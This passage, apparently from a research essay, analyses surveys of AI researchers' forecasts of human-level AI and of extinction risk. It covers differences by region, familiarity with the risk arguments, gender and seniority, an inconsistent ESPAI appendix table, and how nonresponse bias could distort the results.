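In 2016, the Asian group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while the North American group's gave the same chance within 74 years. The two countries with the most respondents were even further apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. The 2016 regression, which adjusted for seniority and other factors, gave a similar result. Compared with people who had studied in Asia, those who had studied in North America expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as long (95% range 1.9 to 4.3), and those who had studied in Europe expected it to take 1.7 times as long (1.1 to 2.6).

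The same survey included questions about particular jobs. The table shows the median number of years from 2016 until machines could do each one.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

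The Asian group gave earlier dates than the North American group in every row, but by very different amounts. For truck drivers, the two groups' dates were less than half a year apart. For AI researchers, the Europeans gave the earliest date by almost 30 years. If people who had studied in Asia simply tended to give smaller numbers, the gaps should be more even.

The gap in expected dates for HLMI seems to have narrowed by 2023, when the Asian group expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The 2016 gap was 44 years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one was between Asia and North America alone, with Europeans in between. The forecasts of the field as a whole had also shortened, from 45 years to 24, which leaves less room for disagreement measured in years. If the 24-year figure were a simple weighted average, the Asian group would expect HLMI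 in about 17 years and everyone else in about 28, a wait 1.6 times as long.

ESPAI's 2016 results include no risk estimates by region, so they can't show whether the difference in extinction estimates is equally old.

### Other international surveys

The NLP Community Metasurvey is a poor source on Asia. Only 8% of its 327 respondents, or about 26 people, were in Asia or the Pacific, so estimates for the region have a margin of error of 19 points. About ten were in China and about three each in India and Japan. Michael and colleagues suspect that the low numbers were largely due to how they advertised the survey. They posted about it on the Chinese platform WeChat, but 37% of respondents had heard of it through Twitter, which China blocks.

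The survey provides stronger evidence about the United States and Europe. Michael and colleagues mention no regional difference on the statement about a nuclear-scale catastrophe, but their list of the ten strongest correlations would omit a gap of up to about 18 points between respondents in the United States and everyone else.

Answers to another question, whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, differed greatly by location. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that it could, compared with 31% in Europe, although they work in the same field and most are academics. People who agreed were also more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards AGI, so the disagreement extends to the future of AI. This regional difference doesn't mean that researchers in different places also differ about catastrophe.

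A deliberately international study can still have too few people from one region to estimate their views precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from late 2025, had 272 experts. A region that supplied one in sixteen of them would have 17 people and a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. Even that margin assumes random sampling, which Delphi panels don't use.

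The Delphi method also makes regional comparisons harder, because participants see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds and can then revise their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it may also draw people from different regions towards a common answer. First-round ratings would be a better guide to regional differences than final ones.

### Surveys and interviews about China

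Surveys conducted in China avoid one of ESPAI's problems because they reach people who stayed in the country. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) surveyed opinion in China on whether strong AI can and should be developed. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) used an online questionnaire to study reactions to the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The two surveys are not fully independent, because Yi Zeng co-authored the first and directs the centre that produced the second.

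Views on strong AI or a pause are not good substitutes for a risk estimate. Someone may oppose strong AI because it would take jobs or concentrate power, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still reject a pause because they expect rivals to ignore it. The survey about the pause letter also covered academics, industry and the general public, while ESPAI's respondents had all published at leading AI venues. A gap between the two surveys' results could come from differences in question, country or profession.

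Public opinion is an unreliable guide to researchers' views, and outsiders may also misjudge public opinion. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter about Chinese AI, questions sweeping claims that the Chinese public is more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In one international survey it cites, 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans. In a 2019 poll, 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to a question about AI.

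Interviews give a different impression of Chinese opinion than ESPAI's early dates do. Field and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research communities reported widespread scepticism about this. One professor from China had raised the idea on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and said people there didn't think it was possible. The professor also said that Chinese AI companies focus on applications and "just want to use AI to make some money."

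This is weak evidence about Chinese researchers because it is mostly second-hand, and people who reply to a Weibo post may not work in AI. Field and colleagues call their international comparisons speculative. The professor they quote also doesn't fit the description, having predicted elsewhere in the interview that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means".

Even if the report is accurate, it is compatible with the ESPAI results. A researcher can expect steady progress to produce machines that match people at every task within 20 years and still doubt that those machines will then improve themselves explosively. ESPAI also counts many people who have left Asia as Asian, while the professor was describing people in China.

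Interviewees described European researchers, particularly those in Germany and the United Kingdom, as also more sceptical than those in Silicon Valley. If they are right, Silicon Valley is the outlier rather than China.

### Does the timing of HLMI explain the gap in risk?

People who expect HLMI sooner have a reason to give higher risk estimates, because there is less time to make it safe and more chance that it will arrive within whatever period they have in mind. The gap in timing that this explanation relies on is well established. The explanation also seems to fit the difference between the questions, though this is weak evidence for it. Respondents to the long-run impact question assumed that HLMI would exist, which should remove much of the effect of timing, and the median for "extremely bad" was 5% everywhere. But that median would probably have been the same even if the Asian group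 had been somewhat more worried.

An 11-year difference in expected dates is also too small to justify doubling a risk estimate by itself. Suppose everyone thinks HLMI would bring a 10% risk of extinction if it arrived within a century. If the Asian group gives it a 90% chance of arriving in time and everyone else gives it 80%, the two groups should answer 9% and 8%. Because answers are bunched, a difference of this size might still be enough to double a median. But when the whole field's expected date became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, its risk estimates didn't rise.

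Earlier forecast dates for HLMI may better explain the greater optimism. Someone who expects HLMI within two decades may think more highly of the technology and so expect larger benefits. But this is a guess, since Grace and colleagues don't report whether respondents who gave early dates were more optimistic than others from the same region.

### National debate

Researchers may also absorb the views of the country where they trained, as the social explanation would suggest, but views within the Chinese debate are mixed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, covered a panel of prominent Chinese experts who had attended an international meeting on AI safety in Beijing in March 2024 and helped to draft a statement on "red lines", or limits that AI development should not cross. Field and colleagues quote its rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit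 human approval. This rule directly addresses the scenario that, according to their interviewees, Chinese researchers tend to dismiss.

Other Chinese experts share the goal of building advanced AI but question the American route to it. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) summarises an interview in which Zhu, a well-known AI researcher, argued against following the American focus on large language models. He wanted China to explore several paths to general-purpose AI in parallel, including models of human cognition and methods that need little data. A researcher with this view might be sceptical of ChatGPT and still expect HLMI fairly soon.

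The Asian group's median extinction estimate in ESPAI 2023 was higher than that of other respondents. It should have been lower if the scepticism reported in the interviews were typical of Asia and shaped researchers' views of risk. This isn't a refutation, because the interviews took place two years after the survey and China is only part of Asia. Explaining the result by national debate would still require evidence about what researchers heard as students, and from whom.

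The comparison between the United States and Europe is better documented. In 2022, the share of language researchers who said language models can understand language was 30 points higher in the United States than in Europe, but ESPAI's median extinction estimate was 5% for both. In 2016, the North American group expected HLMI later than the Europeans did. The 2016 and 2022 surveys define region differently and are six years apart, but their results don't suggest that researchers on each continent share one general attitude to AI that determines their answers to every question.

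A researcher's employer may matter more than their country. Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading AI companies regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their managers' encouragement. One doctoral student thought that anyone who raised the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

### Language

ESPAI's invitations, like the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, were in English, which is more likely to be a second or third language for people who studied in Asia. Someone who took the uncommon word "disempowerment" to mean a loss of influence, rather than a permanent loss of control over humanity's future, would reasonably give it a higher probability. The long-run impact question used simpler words, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the Asian median for that question was no higher. This is consistent with a language effect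 but is weak evidence for one, because that median is so insensitive to differences in the answers.

Few respondents probably misunderstood the questions, because they had published papers at English-language venues and a probability means the same in any language. Misunderstanding also does not easily explain the earlier dates for HLMI. In 2016, the Asian and North American groups gave nearly the same date for truck drivers but differed by a decade on shop assistants, although the questions had the same form.

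AI Impacts could test at little expense whether language explains the regional gap by offering a random half of the respondents who studied in China a Chinese version of the extinction questions. If the median fell to 5% in that half but stayed at 10% in the other, and the share giving at least 10% differed between the halves by more than could be expected from chance, language would explain much of the gap.

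### Who emigrates and who publishes

People who publish at ESPAI's venues may not be typical of researchers from the region where they studied. If the professor is right that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications, many of their engineers will rarely publish at NeurIPS. The Chinese researchers who do publish there may be more interested in general AI than their colleagues, and may therefore expect it sooner and think it matters more. People in Asia were also slightly less likely than others to answer the survey.

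Emigration could shrink the measured gap between regions or create one. Suppose half of the respondents who studied in Asia now work abroad and have come to share the views of their colleagues there. A 5-point gap for the whole group would then require a 10-point gap among those who stayed. Alternatively, those who stayed may have the same views as everyone else, while those who moved abroad to work on AI expect the most from it, good and bad. The gap would then reflect who chooses to leave, not what people in Asia think. AI Impacts could distinguish these possibilities by adding one question about where respondents work now and comparing those who stayed in Asia with those who left.

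The Asian group may also contain more newcomers, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. People with less than five years in their field were about 7 percentage points more likely than others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 60% of the Asian group were newcomers, compared with 45% of everyone else, that would raise the Asian share by about one point. Seniority is even less likely to explain the gap in expected dates, because that gap remained when the 2016 regression controlled for seniority.

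## Does familiarity with the arguments predict more than field, seniority or region?

The published surveys don't show that familiarity with the arguments predicts views on AI risk better than field, seniority or region. In ESPAI 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. People who had studied in Asia differed from other respondents by about as much. Researchers who know more about AI safety do tend to be more concerned, but their concern could be either a cause or a result of reading about it.

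### Amount of thought in ESPAI 2023

ESPAI asked all respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Each of the five answers came with an example, which AI Impacts lists in its FAQ. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, "a lot" meant having thought enough to have one's own views, and "a great deal" meant that it had been a particular interest. Grace and colleagues combined the top two answers to get the 9% median and the bottom two to get the 5% median.

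The median answer in the first group, the people who had thought most, was 9%. Hardly anyone answers 9% to a question like this, so the median probably fell just below the many answers of 10%. At most half of the group can have answered 10% or more, compared with about 47% of all respondents across the three extinction questions combined. The group makes up about 41% of respondents, going by the sizes in the paper, so at least 44% of everyone else must have answered 10% or more. The share answering 10% or more was therefore at most about 6 percentage points higher among the people who had thought most than among everyone else.

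For the Asian group, whose median was 10%, the same calculation gives a gap of at least about 6 points. On these figures, the region where researchers studied predicts their answers at least as well as whether they have thought a lot about the subject. The gap between those who had thought least and those who had thought most may be larger, but if concern rises steadily with thought, it can't be much more than 15 points.

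How much researchers have thought about a topic is also an imperfect measure of their familiarity with the risk arguments. A researcher who has spent years thinking about mass unemployment could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having read anything about extinction. Another may have read one book on AI risk, found it absurd and given the subject little further thought, and would probably answer "a little". The gap might be larger or smaller if the survey had asked what people had read.

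### A conflict between two tables

One table in the paper's appendix seems to give much stronger evidence, but its figures don't fit the medians that another table on the same page gives for the same question. In the first table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad long-run outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. If correct, that 37-point gap would make amount of thought by far the best predictor in ESPAI.

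| | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |

If the median for "extremely bad" among people who had thought a lot was 5%, at least half of them gave 5% or less, so it can't be true that 71% gave more than 10%. The medians and shares for "extremely good" also conflict in both columns. If the median is 15%, at least half of the group must be above 10%, but the table of shares has 41%. If the median is 10%, at most half can be above 10%, but the table has 68%.

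The table that splits respondents by amount of thought labels its groups only "having thought more" and "having thought less", so the groups might differ from those in the table of shares. But the conflict remains whichever group includes the people who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought, because the other group still has an impossible figure for "extremely good".

The overall results show that the table of shares is wrong. Of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run question, 38%, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10%. According to the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject (about 790) and 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it (about 210) gave more than 10%. That would leave fewer than 30 people, or about 3%, among the other 970 respondents, most of whom had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount.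 It is hard to believe that high estimates would be so much rarer among them than among those who had thought about it less or more.

The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the answers to the extinction questions. At most half of the same group gave 10% or more on those questions, even though respondents as a whole gave higher probabilities on them than on the long-run question.

No single obvious mistake would explain the table of shares. If the column headings were swapped, both "extremely good" figures would make sense, but 71% would then belong to the people who had thought little, whose median was also 5%. A second mistake could explain this if 71% were the share who gave 10% *or less*. The corrected figures would then be 34% for those who had thought a lot and 29% for those who had thought little. Alternatively, the headings may be right and three of the four shares the wrong way round.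 The figures would then be 29% for those who had thought a lot and 34% for those who had thought little, making the first group slightly less worried. These explanations are guesses, but they show that the table is not reliable enough to establish which group was more worried.

AI Impacts doesn't appear to have published a correction. The figures appeared in Grace and colleagues' preprint in January 2024 and were unchanged in the journal version in October 2025. The AI Impacts results page, last modified in July 2025, has no breakdown by amount of thought. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the best-known reanalysis of the survey, is about when respondents expected AI to reach human level. The survey answers are public, so recalculating the four percentages should take an afternoon.

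Until someone does, the medians are the figures to use. They agree with the results for the whole sample, and the AI Impacts FAQ repeats the 5% extinction median for people who had thought little. The 71% and 41% should not be cited. Without them, there is less support for the statement in the paper's discussion that participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher credence to extremely bad outcomes. The extinction questions support it modestly, but the medians on the long-run question are equal.

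The medians suggest that people who had thought more also expected better outcomes, since they gave "extremely good" 15% instead of 10%. Like the Asian group, they seem to think AI will matter more, for better or worse. If the arguments for risk set them apart, one would expect them to give higher probabilities only to bad outcomes.

### Familiarity with AI safety concepts

Field's survey of AI experts asked more directly what researchers know, and it measured knowledge of the arguments better than ESPAI's questions did. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Those least familiar with the concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

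Field writes that the lack of knowledge "appears to significantly influence risk assessment", but a correlation can't establish influence, since worried researchers may seek out the literature. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their results on how much thought respondents had given the subject. Familiarity with terms is also an imperfect measure of familiarity with ideas. A researcher may have worked out why a machine might resist being turned off without having come across the phrase "instrumental convergence".

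Many researchers think concern about AI comes from knowing too little. In ESPAI 2023, 671 respondents rated how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely". They may have had the general public in mind. Among researchers, at least, concern doesn't seem to fade with thought, since those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median extinction estimate than those who had thought less about them.

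### Exposing people to the arguments

Surveying people before and after they hear the arguments is a better test of whether the arguments change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports one such study, conducted at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

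Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed a survey both before and after. The main question was ESPAI's general extinction question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of typing a number. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54, or 61%) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

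The change depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about them.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
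| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what should happen if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them, since people who already know them have little to learn from an evening's discussion. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk, so it can't distinguish the effect of the arguments from the effect of an hour with a persuasive speaker. A good talk by a sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far in the other direction. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to report higher estimates, which the anonymous format reduces but can't eliminate. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might well conclude that they hadn't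 known much before. That alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

Before the event, familiarity did not correlate significantly with risk estimates. On its own, this counts against the familiarity explanation, but who chose to attend could have hidden a correlation. The event had an alarming title, and people who knew little about the subject and weren't worried had no particular reason to come. The newcomers who did come were therefore probably more worried than most newcomers.

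The audience was also very different from the researchers who take ESPAI. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. Another 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia, and some of them may have worked in AI. The ten "experts" rated themselves as experts on the risk arguments, which doesn't require experience of machine learning. The median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% range, while the median for nearly the same question in ESPAI was 5%. The size of the change can't be applied to researchers either, because the answer ranges were wide. A move from 4% to 6% would cross from the lowest range to the next, and the analysis would count it as a rise of 10 points.

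Field's experiment is closer to the question because its participants were AI experts. They read a short passage and showed no clear change. But five minutes of reading is much weaker exposure than an hour of discussion, so the two results don't contradict each other. They are consistent with the arguments changing researchers' views a lot, slightly or not at all.

The ESPAI 2023 data could provide a much larger experiment. About half of the respondents read a summary of Russell's argument about capable machines that pursue the wrong goal and try to keep themselves running. Of the 1,322 who rated its importance, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 14% said the problem was unreal or unimportant, according to AI Impacts. Far fewer considered it urgent, with 31% saying that working on it today was more valuable than working on other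 problems in AI and 30% saying it was less valuable. Most researchers who read the argument therefore accept that it describes a real problem, but they can still disagree about how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

Another 1,329 people answered a question about the priority of AI safety research. The two numbers add up to almost exactly the 2,650 who finished the survey, which suggests that each respondent was randomly given one question or the other. The extinction questions came at the end, so anyone with the data could compare the estimates of people who had just read Russell's argument with those of people who hadn't. Grace and colleagues don't report this comparison. With about 1,320 people in each group, a difference of more than 4 percentage points in the share giving a probability of at least 10% would be unlikely to be due to chance.

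The comparison would also have flaws, because reading a paragraph is brief exposure and the other half had read a definition of AI safety research whose examples included work on long-term existential risks. But all participants would be published AI researchers, and their interests and fears would not have determined who read the argument.

### Gender, minority status and employer

In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% of all respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Michael and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant.

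As with seniority, comparing a group with a total that includes it understates the gap. Women made up 25% of respondents, so about 33% of everyone else must have agreed, 13 points fewer than among women. Minority respondents made up 26%, which implies about 30% agreement among the rest and a gap of 23 points. That is larger than any gap by seniority or region that the surveys establish, but the minority group has only about 85 people, and its figure has a margin of error of about 11 points.

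The gaps by gender and by minority status may partly be the same gap. The survey let respondents decide whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority, and because two-thirds of respondents were men, a woman could reasonably say yes. If many women did, the two groups overlap, and the figures can't show whether gender matters apart from minority status.

Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents are more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has disproportionately harmed the groups they belong to. Other answers in the survey fit this idea. Only 37% of women thought language models could understand language, compared with 58% of men, and women were more likely to think current methods would need help from linguistic theory (65% against 42%). So their greater concern about catastrophe probably doesn't come from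 a higher opinion of AI's abilities. Someone can fear a disaster because people put an unreliable system in charge of something important, which is a different worry from the one in Russell's argument.

ESPAI seems to show the opposite for women, since Grace and colleagues found that they generally expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, both good and bad. This finding apparently comes from the random sample of 369 respondents whose details the team looked up. About one in ten were women, so it would rest on fewer than 40 people. Both results could be right. A woman who gives an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance has a less extreme view than a male colleague who gives it 15% or 0%, and she may still call a catastrophe "plausible". A disaster on the scale of a nuclear war could also fall under ESPAI's milder category, "on balance bad".

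Working in academia rather than industry seems to make little difference to researchers' views. The two groups gave the same median estimate for extinction and, on the long-run question, the same medians for bad outcomes. Medians for good outcomes were slightly higher in industry, at 12.75% against 10% for "extremely good" and 30% against 25% for "on balance good".

### Could these characteristics explain the other patterns?

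Confounding occurs when a third factor, linked to both a group and an opinion, makes the group appear to affect the opinion. Suppose that, wherever they studied, 60% of researchers who know the risk arguments well are worried, compared with 30% of those who don't. In region A, 70 of 100 researchers know the arguments well, and in region B 30 of 100 do. Region A then has 42 + 9 = 51 worried researchers and region B has 18 + 21 = 39. The regions differ by 12 points even though region has no effect of its own.

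The size of such a gap is the difference in the make-up of the two groups multiplied by the difference in opinion. In the example this is 40% × 30 points, or 12 points. The same multiplication gives a rough idea of how much the known characteristics could explain:

- **Thought and region.** If half of the Asian group had thought a lot about the subject and only 35% of everyone else had, a 6-point difference in opinion would produce a regional gap of 0.9 points. The actual gap is probably at least 5 or 6.
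- **Gender and seniority.** If 25% of newcomers and 10% of veterans were women, and women were 13 points more likely to be worried, newcomers would look 2 points more worried. The gap in ESPAI is about 13 points, and there the evidence on women points in a different direction anyway.
- **Gender and research area.** Women made up 25% of respondents in the NLP survey and about 10% in ESPAI. This would raise agreement in the NLP survey by about 2 points, too little to affect any comparison between the two.

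Confounding can also hide a difference. Veterans have had more years to think about where AI is heading. If they have thought about it more, and if people who have thought about it more tend to give higher estimates, then veterans and newcomers who have thought about it equally would differ by more than they do in the raw figures.

A regression could deal with all of these characteristics at once. For example, a logistic regression would model the probability *p* that a respondent gives at least 10%:

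log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × Asia + *b*₂ × years in field + *b*₃ × thought + *b*₄ × woman + …

"Asia" is 1 for people who studied there and 0 for everyone else, and *b*₁ measures how much the answer differs between someone who studied in Asia and someone who didn't but is alike in everything else on the list. If *b*₁ were 0.2, and the person who studied elsewhere had a 44% chance of giving an answer of at least 10%, the person who studied in Asia would have a 49% chance. If *b*₁ were close to zero once the model included thought, differences in how much people had thought about the subject would explain most of the regional difference.

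Even then, the regression couldn't show why. Studying in Asia might lead people to think more about powerful AI, and that thinking might raise their estimates. Region would then act through thought, and holding thought constant would remove a real effect of region. Or people may think about the subject because they are worried, in which case the regression would be using a result of concern to explain concern. It would be safest to run the regression with and without the measure of thought and report both results.

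No one appears to have published such a regression for risk estimates. In the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues compare respondents on one characteristic at a time, and the regression from the 2016 round was about the timing of HLMI. The ESPAI data would allow part of the analysis, since nearly everyone answered the long-run question and the question about how much thought they had given the subject, and region is recorded for most respondents. Gender and citations would be harder to include because the team looked them up for only a small sample.

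Such a model would probably leave most of the disagreement unexplained. A 6-point gap between the people who had thought a lot and everyone else accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in who gives at least 10%, and even the 23-point gap by minority status accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the NLP survey. Two researchers of the same sex who studied in the same region, have spent equally long in the field and have thought about AI equally often could easily give answers as far apart as 1% and 30%.

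## Could nonresponse have produced the patterns?

Nonresponse could have produced the smaller differences between groups, including the lower risk estimates of researchers with long careers, but it probably didn't produce the regional gap in expected dates for HLMI. Most of the people selected for the surveys did not take part, and nobody knows how they would have answered. AI Impacts has fairly good arguments that nonresponse didn't create ESPAI's 5% median, but those arguments are much weaker for comparisons between groups.

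### Response rates

| Survey | Responses counted | People invited or eligible | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2,652 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | about 4,300 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 18,459 | 15% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 327 | 6,323 | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 | 99,516 | 4% |

The response rates are calculated differently. The 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues counts only the responses they analysed, while the 7.6% they report counts all 7,595 people who started their survey. ESPAI's 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. On a roughly comparable basis, 18% of the people ESPAI reached in 2023 opened the survey and 14% finished it, compared with 7.6% and 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues. ESPAI's rates were therefore two to three times as high, rather than the roughly four times implied by comparing 15% with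 4%.

Payment and reminders explain some of the difference in response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and sent two reminders, while AI Impacts paid $50 and sent at least four. In a small pilot before its main survey, AI Impacts offered money to one of two random groups, and that group responded at a substantially higher rate. But paying $50 doesn't guarantee a 15% response rate. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey that recruited authors from the same six venues, paid the same amount and used a neutral invitation, but had a response rate of only 6.2%.

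AI Impacts has released the 2024 round of ESPAI as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its response rate was probably much lower than in 2023. Katja Grace has mentioned that the 2024 round had tens of thousands of nonrespondents, and if there were at least 20,000, the rate was about 7% at most.

### What a low rate allows

In ESPAI 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If 15% of the people invited responded, the respondents who gave that answer make up about 6% of everyone invited (0.15 × 38%). The views of the other 85% are unknown, so the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the nonrespondents would give that answer, to about 91% (6% + 85%), if all of them would.

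Without an assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey shows only that the share lies between 6% and 91%. The same calculation for the NLP survey's 36% gives a range from 2% to 97%. If each group's share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, the gap between two groups could be up to 85 points in either direction.

The ends of these ranges are not credible. A true share of 6% would mean that, among more than 15,000 researchers who did not respond to the invitation, not one would give an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance. The range is still useful because it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about nonrespondents. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

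How far off the result really is depends on two things, the share of people who didn't respond and how different their views are:

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share)

If 30% of nonrespondents would give at least 10%, the error is 0.85 × (38 − 30), or about 7 points, and the true share for the field is 31%. With a response rate of 60% and the same difference in views, the error would be about 3 points. If respondents and nonrespondents held the same views, the error would be zero at any response rate, so a low rate allows for bias but is not evidence of it.

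Both sides of the argument have cited norms about response rates. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Their critics cite medical journals that refuse surveys with rates below 60% or 65%. Neither norm is strong evidence about whether nonresponse biased the results. Low rates can bias results even if they are common, and a sample with a high rate can still be unrepresentative if the list of invitations was unusual. Müller and Bostrom got their highest rate, 65%, from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who are hardly typical of AI researchers.

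### Who answered in 2023

AI Impacts did more than most survey teams to find out how nonrespondents differed from respondents. Grace and colleagues took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents and looked up each person's gender, region, citation count and PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry.

| Group | Reported ratio | What the journal version compares respondents with |
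|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% | Nonrespondents |
| Women | 66% | Nonrespondents |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% | The base rate |
| People in Asia | 84% | The base rate |

The ratio differs slightly depending on whether respondents are compared with nonrespondents or with everyone invited. If women were 10% of respondents and 15% of nonrespondents, they were about 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. But they were about 14% of everyone invited, so their response rate was about 70% of the base rate (the rate for the whole list). In AI Impacts' FAQ from October 2025, Grace gives the same 66% for women but compares it with the base rate, so one of the two descriptions must be slightly wrong. The FAQ also describes the Asian group as people who took their first degree in Asia, while the journal version refers to "people in Asia". Neither discrepancy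 matters much for the calculations here, because on any reading roughly 10% of industry researchers, women and highly cited authors responded, and about 13% of the Asian group.

Reweighting can correct the overall results for these imbalances by counting each answer from an underrepresented group a little more than once. People who had studied in Asia were about 39% of respondents whose region is known. If they responded at 84% of the base rate, their share should have been 39 / 0.84, or about 46%, and each of their answers should count about 1.2 times. If the Asian group was 5 percentage points more likely than everyone else to give at least a 10% chance of extinction, the correction would raise the overall share giving that answer by 0.07 × 5, or less than half a point. Even if the gap were 20 points, the overall share would rise by about 1.5 points.

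Correcting for Asia raises the overall risk estimate, as Grace points out, so this imbalance makes researchers look less worried than they are. The other corrections would also be small. Only about one in ten respondents were women, academics and industry researchers had equal medians, and highly cited authors gave answers close to the average.

Reweighting can't correct comparisons between groups for nonresponse. Counting every answer from Asia 1.2 times gives Asia more weight in the total but doesn't change the median for Asia. Reweighting is also valid only if the people in Asia who answered have the same views as those who didn't, which is uncertain.

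The check didn't cover research area, so nobody knows whether vision researchers, for example, were less likely to respond than reinforcement learning researchers. It also couldn't cover opinions, because researchers seldom state a probability of human extinction on their websites.

### The dispute over ESPAI's method

Several researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey explained their objections in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked being told to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying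 how it would happen.

Dietterich is missing from the results because of his scepticism, a clear example of the bias that critics suspect. But other critics, such as Van Erven, are in the data, and two people aren't enough to show which is more common.

A forum commenter called lilly made the statistical argument in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024). Lilly wrote that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently if they had. Lilly had defended an earlier round of the survey to a computer science professor, who replied that its results didn't match what colleagues said in conversation.

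Paul Christiano responded by considering how large the bias would have to be. If people who give at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, a reported 40% would really be about 20%. He found a factor of three, or even two, implausibly large for a survey advertised as being about AI progress. Some demographic groups were about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, and Christiano thought 1.5 was a more reasonable guess for differences by opinion, in either direction. The true share would then be about 30% or 50%. For the 38% reported in the long-run question, response rates 1.5, 2 and 3 times as high as everyone else's would imply true shares of 29%, 23% and 17%.

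Grace's fullest reply is the FAQ. Its main arguments are these:

- The invitation was vague. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- People who started the survey nearly always finished it. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have walked out over the questions on extinction.
- Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall.

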